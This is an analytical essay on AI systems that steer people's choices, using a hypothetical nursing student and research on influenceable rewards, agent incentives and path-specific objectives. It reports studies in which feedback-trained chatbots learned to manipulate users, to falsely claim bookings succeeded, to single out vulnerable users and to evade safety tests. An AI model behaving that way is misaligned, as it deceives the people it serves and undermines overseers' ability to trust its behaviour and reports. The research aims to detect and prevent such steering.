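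Yudkowsky's main argument is that a collective procedure can decide to give each individual control, but a system that starts with individual control cannot change its own rules. If only the reverse change were possible, he would start with individual control instead. He concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to build a procedure that allows coercion. He expects humanity to add a bill of rights later, but won't write one himself because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

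This is a good reason for modesty, but collective decisions can also be irreversible. A majority that used the procedure to exclude a minority would have no need to readmit that minority. Leaving out rights is also a choice about what the majority may do, and Yudkowsky says that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision. One could, for example, include a temporary right against being steered, which would lapse once people had voted on it without being steered. He would probably object that this might be one of his three mistakes, but we would have to compare the harm from that mistake with the harm from having no such right.

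A minority that cared strongly about autonomy might still win protection without a bill of rights. Arbital discusses a parliament-like system in which people can spend most of their influence on what matters most to them. Vegans could protect animals this way if most other people didn't care much about the issue.

But giving weight to strong preferences can also be dangerous, as Thomas Cederborg pointed out and Yudkowsky accepted in a 2023 addition to the Arbital page. Suppose that a random person gets to rule the world if negotiations fail, and that 1% of people would create hell for everyone else while the other 99% would create heaven. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the gamble is worth $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$ to the 99%. They would do slightly better to give the 1% every resource in exchange for not being harmed. The details of the bargaining rule could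 therefore determine whether a minority can defend itself or take everything.

### The Last Judge and the right to disagree

As protection, Yudkowsky offered Rovner a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and say only yes or no. The programmers could stop the project but not adjust the result to suit themselves or, as he put it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He would let them try perhaps three different procedures, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$.

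He wasn't sure even a veto was wise. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be appalled by interracial marriage, and even some abolitionists might wonder whether ending slavery had been a mistake. But without a check, nobody would notice if the procedure had gone badly wrong. To limit the temptation to interfere, Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge says no, so the programmers learn nothing else about the result.

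The Last Judge could prevent a catastrophe but would do little to help Mara. The judge has to accept or reject the whole future, and few people would reject a world without disease or war just because its calendars sent reminders on evenings when people were tired. Yudkowsky gives the programmers no further special role after the AI starts.

Yudkowsky leaves people free to disagree with the result of the extrapolation. He says CEV has "no moral authority" and that he would feel no obligation to move his opinions towards it, because the extrapolation might be wrong or his own extrapolated wishes might differ from humanity's. He says he needs to make his own decisions so that someday he can grow up and vote. For similar reasons, he thinks CEV shouldn't argue with people or show them its reasoning, and that people should invent their own philosophies instead of asking an AI what they would eventually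 believe.

This would protect Mara's opinions better than her choices. She could still believe she ought to leave while the AI made leaving unlikely, and she might not find out why if it never showed its reasoning. But an AI can keep its moral conclusions to itself and still be open about its methods. It could tell her it chose this evening because she would be tired, without telling her which career she would favour after fifty years of reflection.

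### The order-of-evaluation problem

CEV would also check whether anything people do now threatens something they will value later. But what people value later will depend partly on what the AI does now. Yudkowsky recognised this, and wrote that he was still working out the right order of evaluation to avoid an infinite recursion.

Mara's case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose her system asks whether, in a year, she will think that staying was right, and steers her towards the answer it considers more likely. If $p$ is the chance that she stays, we found that the chance of her later thinking so is

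$$0.10 + 0.85p.$$

Under A, $p$ is 0.55, so there is about a 57% chance that she will think staying was right. The system therefore switches to C, which raises $p$ to 0.97 and the chance of approval to about 92%. When it checks its forecast again, the plan looks even better.

If the system had started in a worse week, when Mara had only a 40% chance of staying, the forecast would have been $0.10 + 0.85 \times 0.40 = 0.44$, so the system would have steered her out of training. Her chance of staying would then have fallen to 0.03 and the forecast to about 13%, again confirming the plan. The tipping point is $p \approx 0.47$. The system keeps her in nursing above that point and steers her out below it, and either way it can truthfully claim to be following her future judgement.

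Yudkowsky answers that the procedure can repeat but must not be circular, as it would be if we defined wisdom as whatever a wiser person would call wisdom. We can ask what Mara would count as wiser if she knew more and thought faster, then ask that wiser Mara the same question, and so on, keeping track of the growing distance from the present Mara. Because the procedure starts from the present Mara, the real effects of C don't have to enter the calculation.

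However, repeating a procedure until its answer stops changing can lead to more than one final answer. The steering system settles after one step in either week, but on opposite careers. Yudkowsky acknowledges that something similar might happen to humanity, with different starting procedures leading to different results, each satisfactory by its own standards. If none stood out as best, he would accept any of them that gave people a good place to live. That is reasonable if the alternative is extinction, but it doesn't help Mara, who has two good lives available and wants to choose between them herself.

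Arbital later ruled out a simpler approach, in which the AI forecasts what people will think in a thousand years and acts on that. One problem is that the AI's actions affect what they will think. A forecast of a world in which the AI did nothing would also be an unreliable guide, since people might have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while modifying their brains. Arbital would instead specify which changes of opinion count as progress, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. A change of opinion that came from talking with experienced nurses could then count, but not one that came from being tired in the evening.

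A check on CEV's output can create another loop. If the modelled people knew that a judge would review their wishes, they might adjust those wishes to get past the judge. Arbital's remedy is to delete this concern about the judge from the model. This avoids the problem, but the designers then decide what the modelled people may think about, and each such decision could let in one of the designers' own preferences.

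### Extrapolating a model and changing a person

Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as an estimate of what would happen if somebody reached into your mind, added knowledge and watched you think for a year or grow up for fifty. Doing this to a real person could be direct goal modification. In CEV, the AI makes the changes only in a model, so they have no effect on the world until the AI acts on the result. When the modelled Fred stops hating Steve, the real Fred's feelings stay the same.

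Suppose a system extrapolates Mara's volition and finds that she would favour nursing. It could tell her so, or keep her training place open while she decides. It could also make her stay in training, or change her to be more like the Mara in its model. All four actions respond to the same prediction, but only the first two leave her free to reach or reject that conclusion herself.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains why D would not make staying right. If a pill would make you think murder was right, you shouldn't conclude that murder would then be right and the pill is therefore harmless. On this theory, what is right for you to do depends on extrapolating your mind as it actually is, so altering your mind can't change the answer. The theory also distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as spinning spirals that hack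 the brain.

A system could not justify changing Mara's values by pointing to her later approval, because the standard is her volition before the change. The year of lunches would fail for the same reason. But C can work without changing her values. If her present volition favours nursing, C helps to satisfy it, so under the theory the system has a reason to use C unless her volition also covers how she decides.

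### Whether CEV would allow C

The best argument that CEV forbids C starts from what people are likely to agree on. People's extrapolated wishes surely differ on whether Mara should be a nurse, but people might well agree that an AI shouldn't wait until they are tired before telling them about a job. Under Yudkowsky's original rules, such a prohibition would need less agreement than a positive plan for her career, and her career is not an emergency.

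CEV might not require the kind of forecasts that C uses. Yudkowsky thinks it is probably impossible to predict that in five years you will walk into a particular barbershop in Spokane. Predicting individuals may be harder still if the AI has to avoid models so detailed that they become conscious. But the AI could be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposal, and this might be enough for emergency help. An AI might not need to forecast what Mara does on a Tuesday evening to learn that most people object to hidden timing.

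The case that CEV allows C is strongest when C is considered as a policy for everyone. Extrapolated people would know that C gives about 336 more people in every thousand an outcome they would favour on reflection, and they might decide that this is worth some hidden influence. Yudkowsky used to oppose even the smallest effect on a person without their consent, but came to think that removing all such effects would destroy a great deal of human nature. If humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured C, nothing in the initial procedure would prevent it.

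The special weight of "stop" doesn't justify C. A defender of C could argue that if leaving would be a mistake, the AI is only warning Mara against it, and that with two options, keeping her from leaving is the same as making her stay. But a mistake of this kind is one she would predictably regret, and if she left, she would have a 90% chance of endorsing the decision a year later. C also cuts her chance of leaving from 45% to 3%, which removes a large part of her possible future.

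The policy argument is stronger, but extrapolated people would also notice that they don't have to choose between A and C. The lunch alone raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.54 to 0.74, about 60% of what C gains. They could approve of the lunch, require the system to tell Mara why it booked it, and give up the remaining 0.136 to keep the tired evening from influencing her decision. This seems the most likely verdict, but it is a guess about what idealised people would think, and how well CEV protects Mara depends on how accurate that guess is.

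### Recent criticism

Some recent writers want a standard that doesn't depend on such a guess. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers defining counsel as pushing someone towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection, and manipulation as pushing them away from it. He doubts that this reflection has a definite result, and wonders whether it would drive a person mad and whether an AI with this aim would still accept correction. The definition also judges influence only by where it leads. C would be counsel if Mara's reflective self favours nursing and manipulation if it favours the job, although the evening would be the same for her in both cases.

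*time to think about asi constitutions*, a forum post proposing a constitution for superintelligence, objects that CEV might produce values we would not now endorse. It might, but a procedure that could only return our present values could not correct our mistakes, as the American from 1800 illustrates. The post accepts a similar risk for its own constitution, and compares it to the Quakers' rejection of slavery when most people around them accepted it. The objection is more serious for autonomy than for other values, because people who had lost control of their decisions would find it harder to reverse a mistake.

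*Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI should support human flourishing, but it doesn't assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint. Instead, it sets nearer goals for many different actors to pursue. This fits Mara's case, since she could flourish in either career. But a system that accepted both careers as good could still pick one and steer her to it, so allowing for several good endpoints doesn't protect her choice.

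Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* for fixed constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that human preferences can't override. They warn that an AI trained purely on outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, such as by overstating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. They therefore refuse to weigh honesty against the benefits of a lie. CEV has no such rule in its starting procedure, so it would permit well-meant deception if extrapolated humanity approved of it.

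A defender of CEV could reply that people would first have to agree on the constraints. Arbital compares CEV to the experimental method, which two scientists can accept in advance even though they disagree about the mass of an electron. People who disagree about steering might accept CEV in the same way. But someone who thinks they have a right not to be steered may be unwilling to let that right depend on CEV's result.

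Fixed constraints also have to be the right ones. Kazeev and Phan would let an AI choose the framing, emphasis and staging of what it tells people, as an honest doctor does. That rule might permit C, because the reminder is accurate and the system chooses only when to send it. But a doctor may spread bad news over two appointments to help the patient take it in. Mara's system picks an evening when she will take in less. A constraint that ruled out C would have to cover the reason for the timing as well as the truth of the message.

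## Checking whether the system's objective rewards steering

Mara's system times an accurate reminder for an evening when she is tired, because its score rises when she becomes more likely to stay. A developer could have seen this in the objective before switching the system on. An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if changing a person's choices or values raises the system's score. Mara's system has this incentive because its score is $0.1 + 0.8p$, where $p$ is the chance that she stays.

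An incentive to steer is harder to find when a system can also change what Mara values. The score her life gets then depends on whether we judge it by her current values, her later values or the values she would hold on reflection.

### A model in which values can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model for such cases. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. In the standard model, each action the system takes leads to a new state with some probability and earns a reward, and a single, fixed reward function determines every reward. In the paper's *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP), the reward function can change over time. The model has five parts, $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$.

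- $S$ is the set of states of the world, such as Mara being in training or in the other city.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge what happens.
- $A$ is the set of actions the system can take.
- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$ and cognitive state $\theta'$.
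- $R_\theta$ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

Because $T$ covers both $s$ and $\theta$, an action can change both Mara's circumstances and how she judges them. If no policy is best according to every reward function she could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to decide which reward functions count.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose recommender system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob wouldn't want this now, but afterwards he would want to see conspiracy theories all the time. The first step scores -100 by his present values, and each later step scores +100 by his new ones. If the system adds up these scores, turning him produces a net gain from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a change most people would welcome,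 so we can't always tell from the mathematics whether the influence is good.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that maximises it makes the person's values develop differently than they would have under inaction. For Mara's calendar, a neutral arrangement such as A is probably the closest equivalent to inaction. They accept that inaction can be hard to define, and think this difficulty calls for more caution about influence.

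### Three periods of Mara's life

Suppose Mara's system can spend the first four months of a year making her love nursing. It fills her calendar with nurses and crowds out her friends, so this period is worth −1 by her original values. Each of the next two four-month periods is worth 10 by her new values and 0 by her original ones. If the system leaves her alone, her values stay the same and each of the three periods is worth 3.

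If we score each period by the values Mara has at the time, influencing her earns $-1 + 10 + 10 = 19$ and leaving her alone earns $3 + 3 + 3 = 9$, so the system should influence her. If we use her original values throughout, influencing her earns $-1 + 0 + 0 = -1$, and the system should leave her alone.

Now suppose Mara's reflective self would rate the three periods 0, 5 and 5 with the influence and 2, 2 and 2 without it. The ratings total 10 if the system influences her and 6 if it doesn't. An objective based on what Mara would endorse on reflection can therefore reward the system for changing her values without asking her.

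Her reflective self might dislike being changed like this. We could include that dislike in the first period's rating, but the system would leave her alone only if the dislike pushed the rating below −4. Good enough later periods would outweigh any fixed dislike. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model represents people's views about influence only indirectly, through the scores. They suggest letting reward functions also score the change from one set of values to another, which might better capture personal autonomy.

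They compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Mara, with the added assumption that the first period is worth 0 by her new values.

| Objective | Values used for scoring | Influence | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has in each period | 19 | 9 |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | 20 | 9 |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | −1 | 9 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had in each period under inaction | −1 | 9 |
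| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has in each period, but her values must develop as they would under inaction | Not allowed | 9 |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, counting only the present period | −1 | 3 |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set, here those of her reflective self | 10 | 6 |
| ParetoUD | All the values she could come to have, none of which may rate the policy below inaction | Not allowed | Allowed |

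Real-time reward and final reward are the most dangerous objectives. Final reward is worse because it ignores what people thought before the system influenced them. It would favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist even if the system had only one step to act. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) roughly maximise real-time reward. They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. They list CEV under privileged reward, which is only as good as the chosen values.

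Initial reward looks safe in the table only because Mara's original values give the changed life a low score. If each later period scored 8 by those values, the system would earn $-1 + 8 + 8 = 15$ by influencing her, and would do so even if she came to hate the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system scored by his original values would push him into it and keep him there. Initial reward can also lock in a person's existing preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will make him one again if he recovers.

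The natural shifts reward objective avoids some of this lock-in by allowing for the ways people change on their own. It doesn't help Derek, though, because he would still want to be a poet if nobody interfered.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the incentive to steer but are often too restrictive. Under the first, inaction was the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples. This is a serious fault in a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want it to influence them. ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability") does better here because it allows influence that isn't a loss by anyone's past, present or possible future values. Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that can't be improved by some values without becoming worse by others. But in Bob's case ParetoUD also allows only inaction, and in Mara's case her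 original values alone rule out the influence.

Myopic reward removes only the incentives that depend on later gains. In Mara's case, influence scores −1 against 3 over one period, but 9 against 6 over two. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can move from one set of values to another but not back. If the new values give a higher long-run average reward than the old values ever could, real-time reward will favour the change once the system plans far enough ahead. But short horizons also leave out delayed harms, such as the loss of a user's trust after clickbait has earned its clicks. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

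Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers may have to choose between a system that does very little and one that relies on a contestable judgement about which influence is good. Their examples are small, but they are enough to show that each objective can fail. They also assume that we know how people's values would change, and having to estimate this would only make the problem harder.

### Following the path from decision to score

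To apply that definition of an incentive, we need to know which policies are optimal, and we rarely know that for a real system. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a check that needs only a *causal influence diagram*, which has nodes for the system's decision, its score and each other relevant variable, with arrows from causes to effects. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if, roughly, its score depends on how its decision affects that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that, when there is a single decision, a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision to the variable and from the variable to the score.

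For the reminder, the path is:

$$\text{hour of the reminder} \rightarrow \text{Mara's inclination} \rightarrow \text{whether she stays} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

The objective may therefore reward the system for controlling her inclination. Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern in a recommender system that picks posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks. If emotional users are easier to predict, the system can get more clicks by upsetting people.

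They propose rewarding the system for the clicks *predicted* by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer raises the score, but the system is still rewarded for showing posts the user would like. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered individually, so that its predictions don't include the effects of earlier posts. We could similarly score Mara's system by how useful a rested Mara would have found each message before the week began. Path-specific objectives extend this idea by leaving out whatever a system gains through a chosen variable.

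The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. If the system were only 51% confident that staying was right for Mara, its score would be $0.49 + 0.02p$. The diagram would be the same as for $0.1 + 0.8p$, even though the system would have a fortieth as much to gain. The diagram also needs enough detail to separate good influence from bad. The news that the other employer is going bankrupt affects the score through Mara's inclination, just as her tiredness does. A designer who cut every path through her inclination would also remove the system's incentive to tell her the news.

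A system with no incentive to control a variable can still change it. For example, it might change Mara's values as a side effect of something else it was rewarded for. Similarly, initial reward gives the system no direct reason to change Derek's values, but making him a poet changes them anyway.

Everitt and colleagues also define a *response incentive*, which exists when every optimal policy responds to a given variable. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from the school they attended. Race affects which school people attend, so the predictions respond to race even though the university never records it. Removing the school from the inputs stops this. This check comes closer to our definition of steering, which depends on what the system would have done if its prediction had been different. If Mara's messages show when she is tired and the system's best choice of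 hour depends on her tiredness, the system has an incentive to respond to it. Hiding the signs of tiredness from the system would remove the incentive, but it would also stop the system from holding back work messages when she needed rest.

Both checks assume we know what causes what, but deployment can change that. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that AI developers typically train systems as if the world will stay the same, although people adapt to a system once they use it. They imagine radiologists who learn to read scans from an AI's annotations and then confirm its suggestions, which the AI treats as evidence that it was right. The remedy for the recommender has the same weakness. If the company retrains its preference model on people who have used the system for a year, the model no longer predicts what the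 original users would have clicked.

### Learning Mara's values without biasing the answer

A system that doesn't know what Mara values may have to find out while acting on her behalf. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied when such a system can bias what it learns. In their running example, a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", so the child would gain from hearing "banker".

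| What the child knows | What asking does | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not what they agree on | Reveals the same fact whichever parent the child asks | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Gives even odds either way, though the parents may disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Lets the child pick the answer by picking the parent | Riggable |

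A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the system can discover but not change. It is *unriggable* if the system's policy does not affect the reward function it should expect to learn, averaged over everything that might happen. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but not the other way round.

An unriggable process can still reward steering. In one chess example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the rule so that it gets the reward if its side loses. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

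Riggable processes are worse. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, whichever career the child ends up pursuing. The child will still ask her, because doing so yields a reward of $10 - 1 = 9$ instead of 1, even though asking the father is better by the standards of both careers.

The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid containing the parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the agent knew this. It avoided asking, so it still counted as undecided, and went for the money. It expected a score of 4.9, but by the doctor's standard it earned −0.1. An agent scored by what the mother would have said went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

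A system that learned Mara's values by asking her a year later would also have a riggable process, because the arrangement it chose would largely determine her answer.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a counterfactual remedy. An agent told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope in an hour's time can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if you instead tell it to maximise the reward that *would* have been written there if you had never switched it on. Mara's system could similarly aim at what she would have concluded without it.

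Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system is running, so this remedy requires the designers to settle a lot in advance. That makes it harder to let Mara correct the system when she changes her mind.

Preventing bias in what the system learns about Mara also doesn't stop it from steering her. Even if its 90% estimate came from an uninfluenceable process, the system would still choose C over A. Such a process protects the system's evidence about what she values, but not how she decides.

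### Whether following a person's intent is enough

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, think it fails to build a system that does what people intend instead of estimating their deeper values, even if the system understands their intentions perfectly. They argue that many proposals for aligning AI treat intent as if nothing influenced it. But upbringing, culture and the AI's own recommendations all shape what people intend. A system scored on how well it satisfies people's intentions can therefore raise its score by making those intentions simpler and easier to satisfy.

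They argue that people might not notice losing control, because evolution gave us only an imperfect sense of the difference between feeling in control and being in control. If so, people wouldn't rate the system lower for the loss.

The forum summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* describes a simulation in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions. The actions differ in how likely they are to pay off but are equally good in the long run. The value the person gets from each action drifts at random. At each step, an AI works out the best action and slightly raises its value, with a nudge 1/200 as strong as the random drift. After 10,000 steps, the person almost always chooses the same action. The result is similar when the AI uses only its initial knowledge of the person's values.

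A push this weak can matter because it accumulates, whereas random changes partly cancel out. 10,000 random steps of size 1 typically move a value by about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. 10,000 nudges of size 1/200 in the same direction would move it by 50.

The simulation shows that such a loss could happen, but not that it will. It assumes that recommending an action makes it more valuable, and it includes nothing that pushes the person back towards variety. The person also earned much more total reward with the AI than without it, so this counts as a loss only if having several live options matters for its own sake.

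One reader of the summary made the related objection that an AI that learned human values would also learn that people want good options and want to choose among them by their own reasoning. The author replied that agency needs priority over other values, because a system that trades it off against them will keep reducing it, and that human values are too flexible to set a firm limit. The reader is right that people value agency, but as the three-period example showed, including something in a score doesn't protect it if enough of something else can outweigh it.

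Mitelut and colleagues therefore add a separate term for agency to the objective. They value each goal available to a person by how much it would contribute to the person's well-being and how achievable it is. After an action, they add up the new values, applying a penalty factor $\zeta$ to any value that has fallen. Suppose nursing and the other city are each worth 5 to Mara, and an action raises nursing to 9 and lowers the city to 2. Without the penalty, the total rises from 10 to 11. With $\zeta = 0.25$, the total is $9 + 0.25 \times 2 = 9.5$, which is below the original 10, so the action counts against the system.

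As written, however, the formula can't penalise the complete loss of a goal. If an action raised nursing to 11 and removed the city, the total would be $11 + \zeta \times 0 = 11$, whatever $\zeta$ is. Mitelut and colleagues introduced the factor partly to stop gains in one goal from justifying the complete loss of another. Subtracting a penalty for every point lost would work better. Even then, the penalty might not apply to C, which leaves both careers open to Mara and changes only which one she is inclined to choose.

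They also accept that calculating the effects on everyone's future agency would be intractable, and suggest checking actions against basic human rights instead. This check would catch some serious abuses but probably not a badly timed reminder. Because they think people can't reliably notice a loss of agency, they want AI systems to judge it, so Mara would have to trust the kind of system she needs protection from.

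### What training on users' approval produces

Kazeev and Phan argue that developers already reward the wrong things, because training on people's immediate preferences favours answers that feel supportive at the time. They add that companies that want to keep their users have little reason to measure long-term effects. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what people want towards whatever is commercially or politically useful, then appears to serve their wishes.

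Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards conversations with very good ratings and away from those with very bad ones. The conversations covered 28 kinds of situation in four groups, with about 128,000 different openings.

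| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful urge, as if in therapy | Supporting the urge | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| A user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user's good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
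| A user asks about politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The third row is closest to Mara's case because the users were undecided and the chatbot gained by changing what they chose to do. The training rewarded conversations of only one or two exchanges, so a short horizon did not prevent the problem. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase much.

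In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of the users easy to exploit. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The average user's experience would reveal very little of this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect it, because the chatbot scored the same as before the training.

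When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A model's written reasoning may not match how it reaches an answer, so this is weak evidence about what produced the replies. But it suggests that asking such a system whether it is acting in Mara's interest would be a poor check.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour, and they admit that the situation with undecided users was unrealistic. We therefore can't use their results to estimate how often deployed chatbots manipulate people. The results do show that a model can learn through ordinary training to exploit an incentive to influence users, without anyone asking for manipulation. The harmful behaviour also appeared in models from another family, Gemma-2, including one with 27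 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem without changing what the chatbot was rewarded for. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. For bookings, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed attempts, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filtering model often missed this subtler steering, so those conversations stayed in the training data.

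## Designing a system that does not select people's choices

Williams and colleagues' filter left the chatbot's reward unchanged. A designer can instead change what a system is rewarded for, set fixed rules for how it acts, or require it to get Mara's agreement before acting. Each option has drawbacks, and a system that predicts people well enough can get around several of them.

### Ignoring the effect on a choice

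An *indifferent* system may predict how an arrangement will affect Mara's choice, but it ignores that effect when selecting an arrangement. Armstrong wants Petrov's butler to choose the breakfast this way.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns a similar idea into a training method. The designer first marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to do harm by deliberately changing. People's political beliefs are one example. There may be no ethical way to rank them, and even if there were, we might not trust a designer to write the ranking. Mara's inclination to stay or go is delicate for the same reasons.

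An ordinary system scores an action by everything that follows from it. A *path-specific objective* leaves out whatever the action achieves by changing the delicate state. Let $U$ be the reward, $a$ the action under consideration and $\bar{a}$ a default action. Let $Z_a$ be the delicate state that would follow from $a$, and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ the one that would follow from the default. The two systems maximise

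$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)] \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific: } \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})].$$

If A is the default for Mara, the system has to treat her chance of staying as 0.55 whatever it does. All four arrangements then score $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.55 = 0.54$, so her choice gives the system no reason to prefer any of them. It has to decide on other grounds, such as whether the reminder will reach her before the job offer expires.

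Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that gets a reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long path is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. Mara's system could likewise respond to a decision she had already made, for instance by blocking out time for her exams, without any incentive to bring that decision about.

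### Defining the neutral baseline

The method needs an estimate of how Mara's inclination would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one.

| Baseline | What the system assumes about Mara's inclination | How this can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | It develops as it would if a trusted default policy ran her calendar | Somebody has to choose the policy, and the system has to simulate a week that never happens |
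| State | It develops as such inclinations usually do | Mara may be unusual, or similar systems may have steered the people she is compared with |
| Fixed | It stays as it was when the system recorded it | She may have changed her mind for good reasons since then |

They prefer the first when a good simulation is available. Ordinary experiments generally can't measure the quantity the method needs for effects over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. The designer also needs a correct causal diagram and some way to observe a person's state of mind.

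A default can also favour one choice. If an old scheduling program sent every message at nine in the evening, a system that took this as its baseline would treat Mara's tiredness at that hour as neutral. A company could pick that default because it had found that evening messages keep people in training. The company would then be steering her through the default, even though the system itself was indifferent to what she chose.

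Some baselines may be neutral, or close to it. Sunstein stretches the term "choice architecture", the way a choice is set up, to cover even a full moon that puts people in a romantic mood. The philosopher Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, compares this to calling uncharted rainforest garden architecture. Many old cities grew without a plan, and we lose a useful distinction if we call them planned because they have a layout. Koralus also points out that researchers find it hard to produce large framing effects, and that many ways of presenting a choice lead to much the same result. In those cases, it hardly matters which one the designer takes as the baseline. It matters for Mara because her choice is so sensitive to the hour.

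A sensible baseline for her would use predictions of how well she will think, but not of what she will decide. For example, the system could send the reminder on a morning when she is likely to be rested. This timing still counts as neutral because the system would pick the same morning if it expected her to leave.

### When harm needs no incentive

Removing the incentive to change Mara's inclination doesn't stop the system from changing it. Suppose the system's remaining task is to make sure she reads her messages, and she reads 95% of evening messages but only 90% of morning ones. The system will send the reminder in the evening, and she will decide when she is tired, just as she does under C.

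Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are pulled in different directions by many influences. An undecided person's inclination is probably less stable, because one lunch raises Mara's chance of staying from 0.55 to 0.80.

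Their second experiment tested a case where this condition fails, using a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific training slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, so it narrows their tastes whether or not its training rewards this.

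Indifference therefore works best against a system that would have to take extra steps to influence people, and less well when ordinary good service happens to change them. The designer also has to decide what counts as delicate, which is a moral judgement.

### What the lower score buys

Choosing A over C lowers the chance of an endorsed outcome from 0.876 to 0.54. The loss is this large only if the system's 90% confidence is justified. If $q$ is the true chance that staying is right for Mara, C's advantage over A is

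$$(0.03 + 0.94q) - (0.45 + 0.10q) = 0.84q - 0.42.$$

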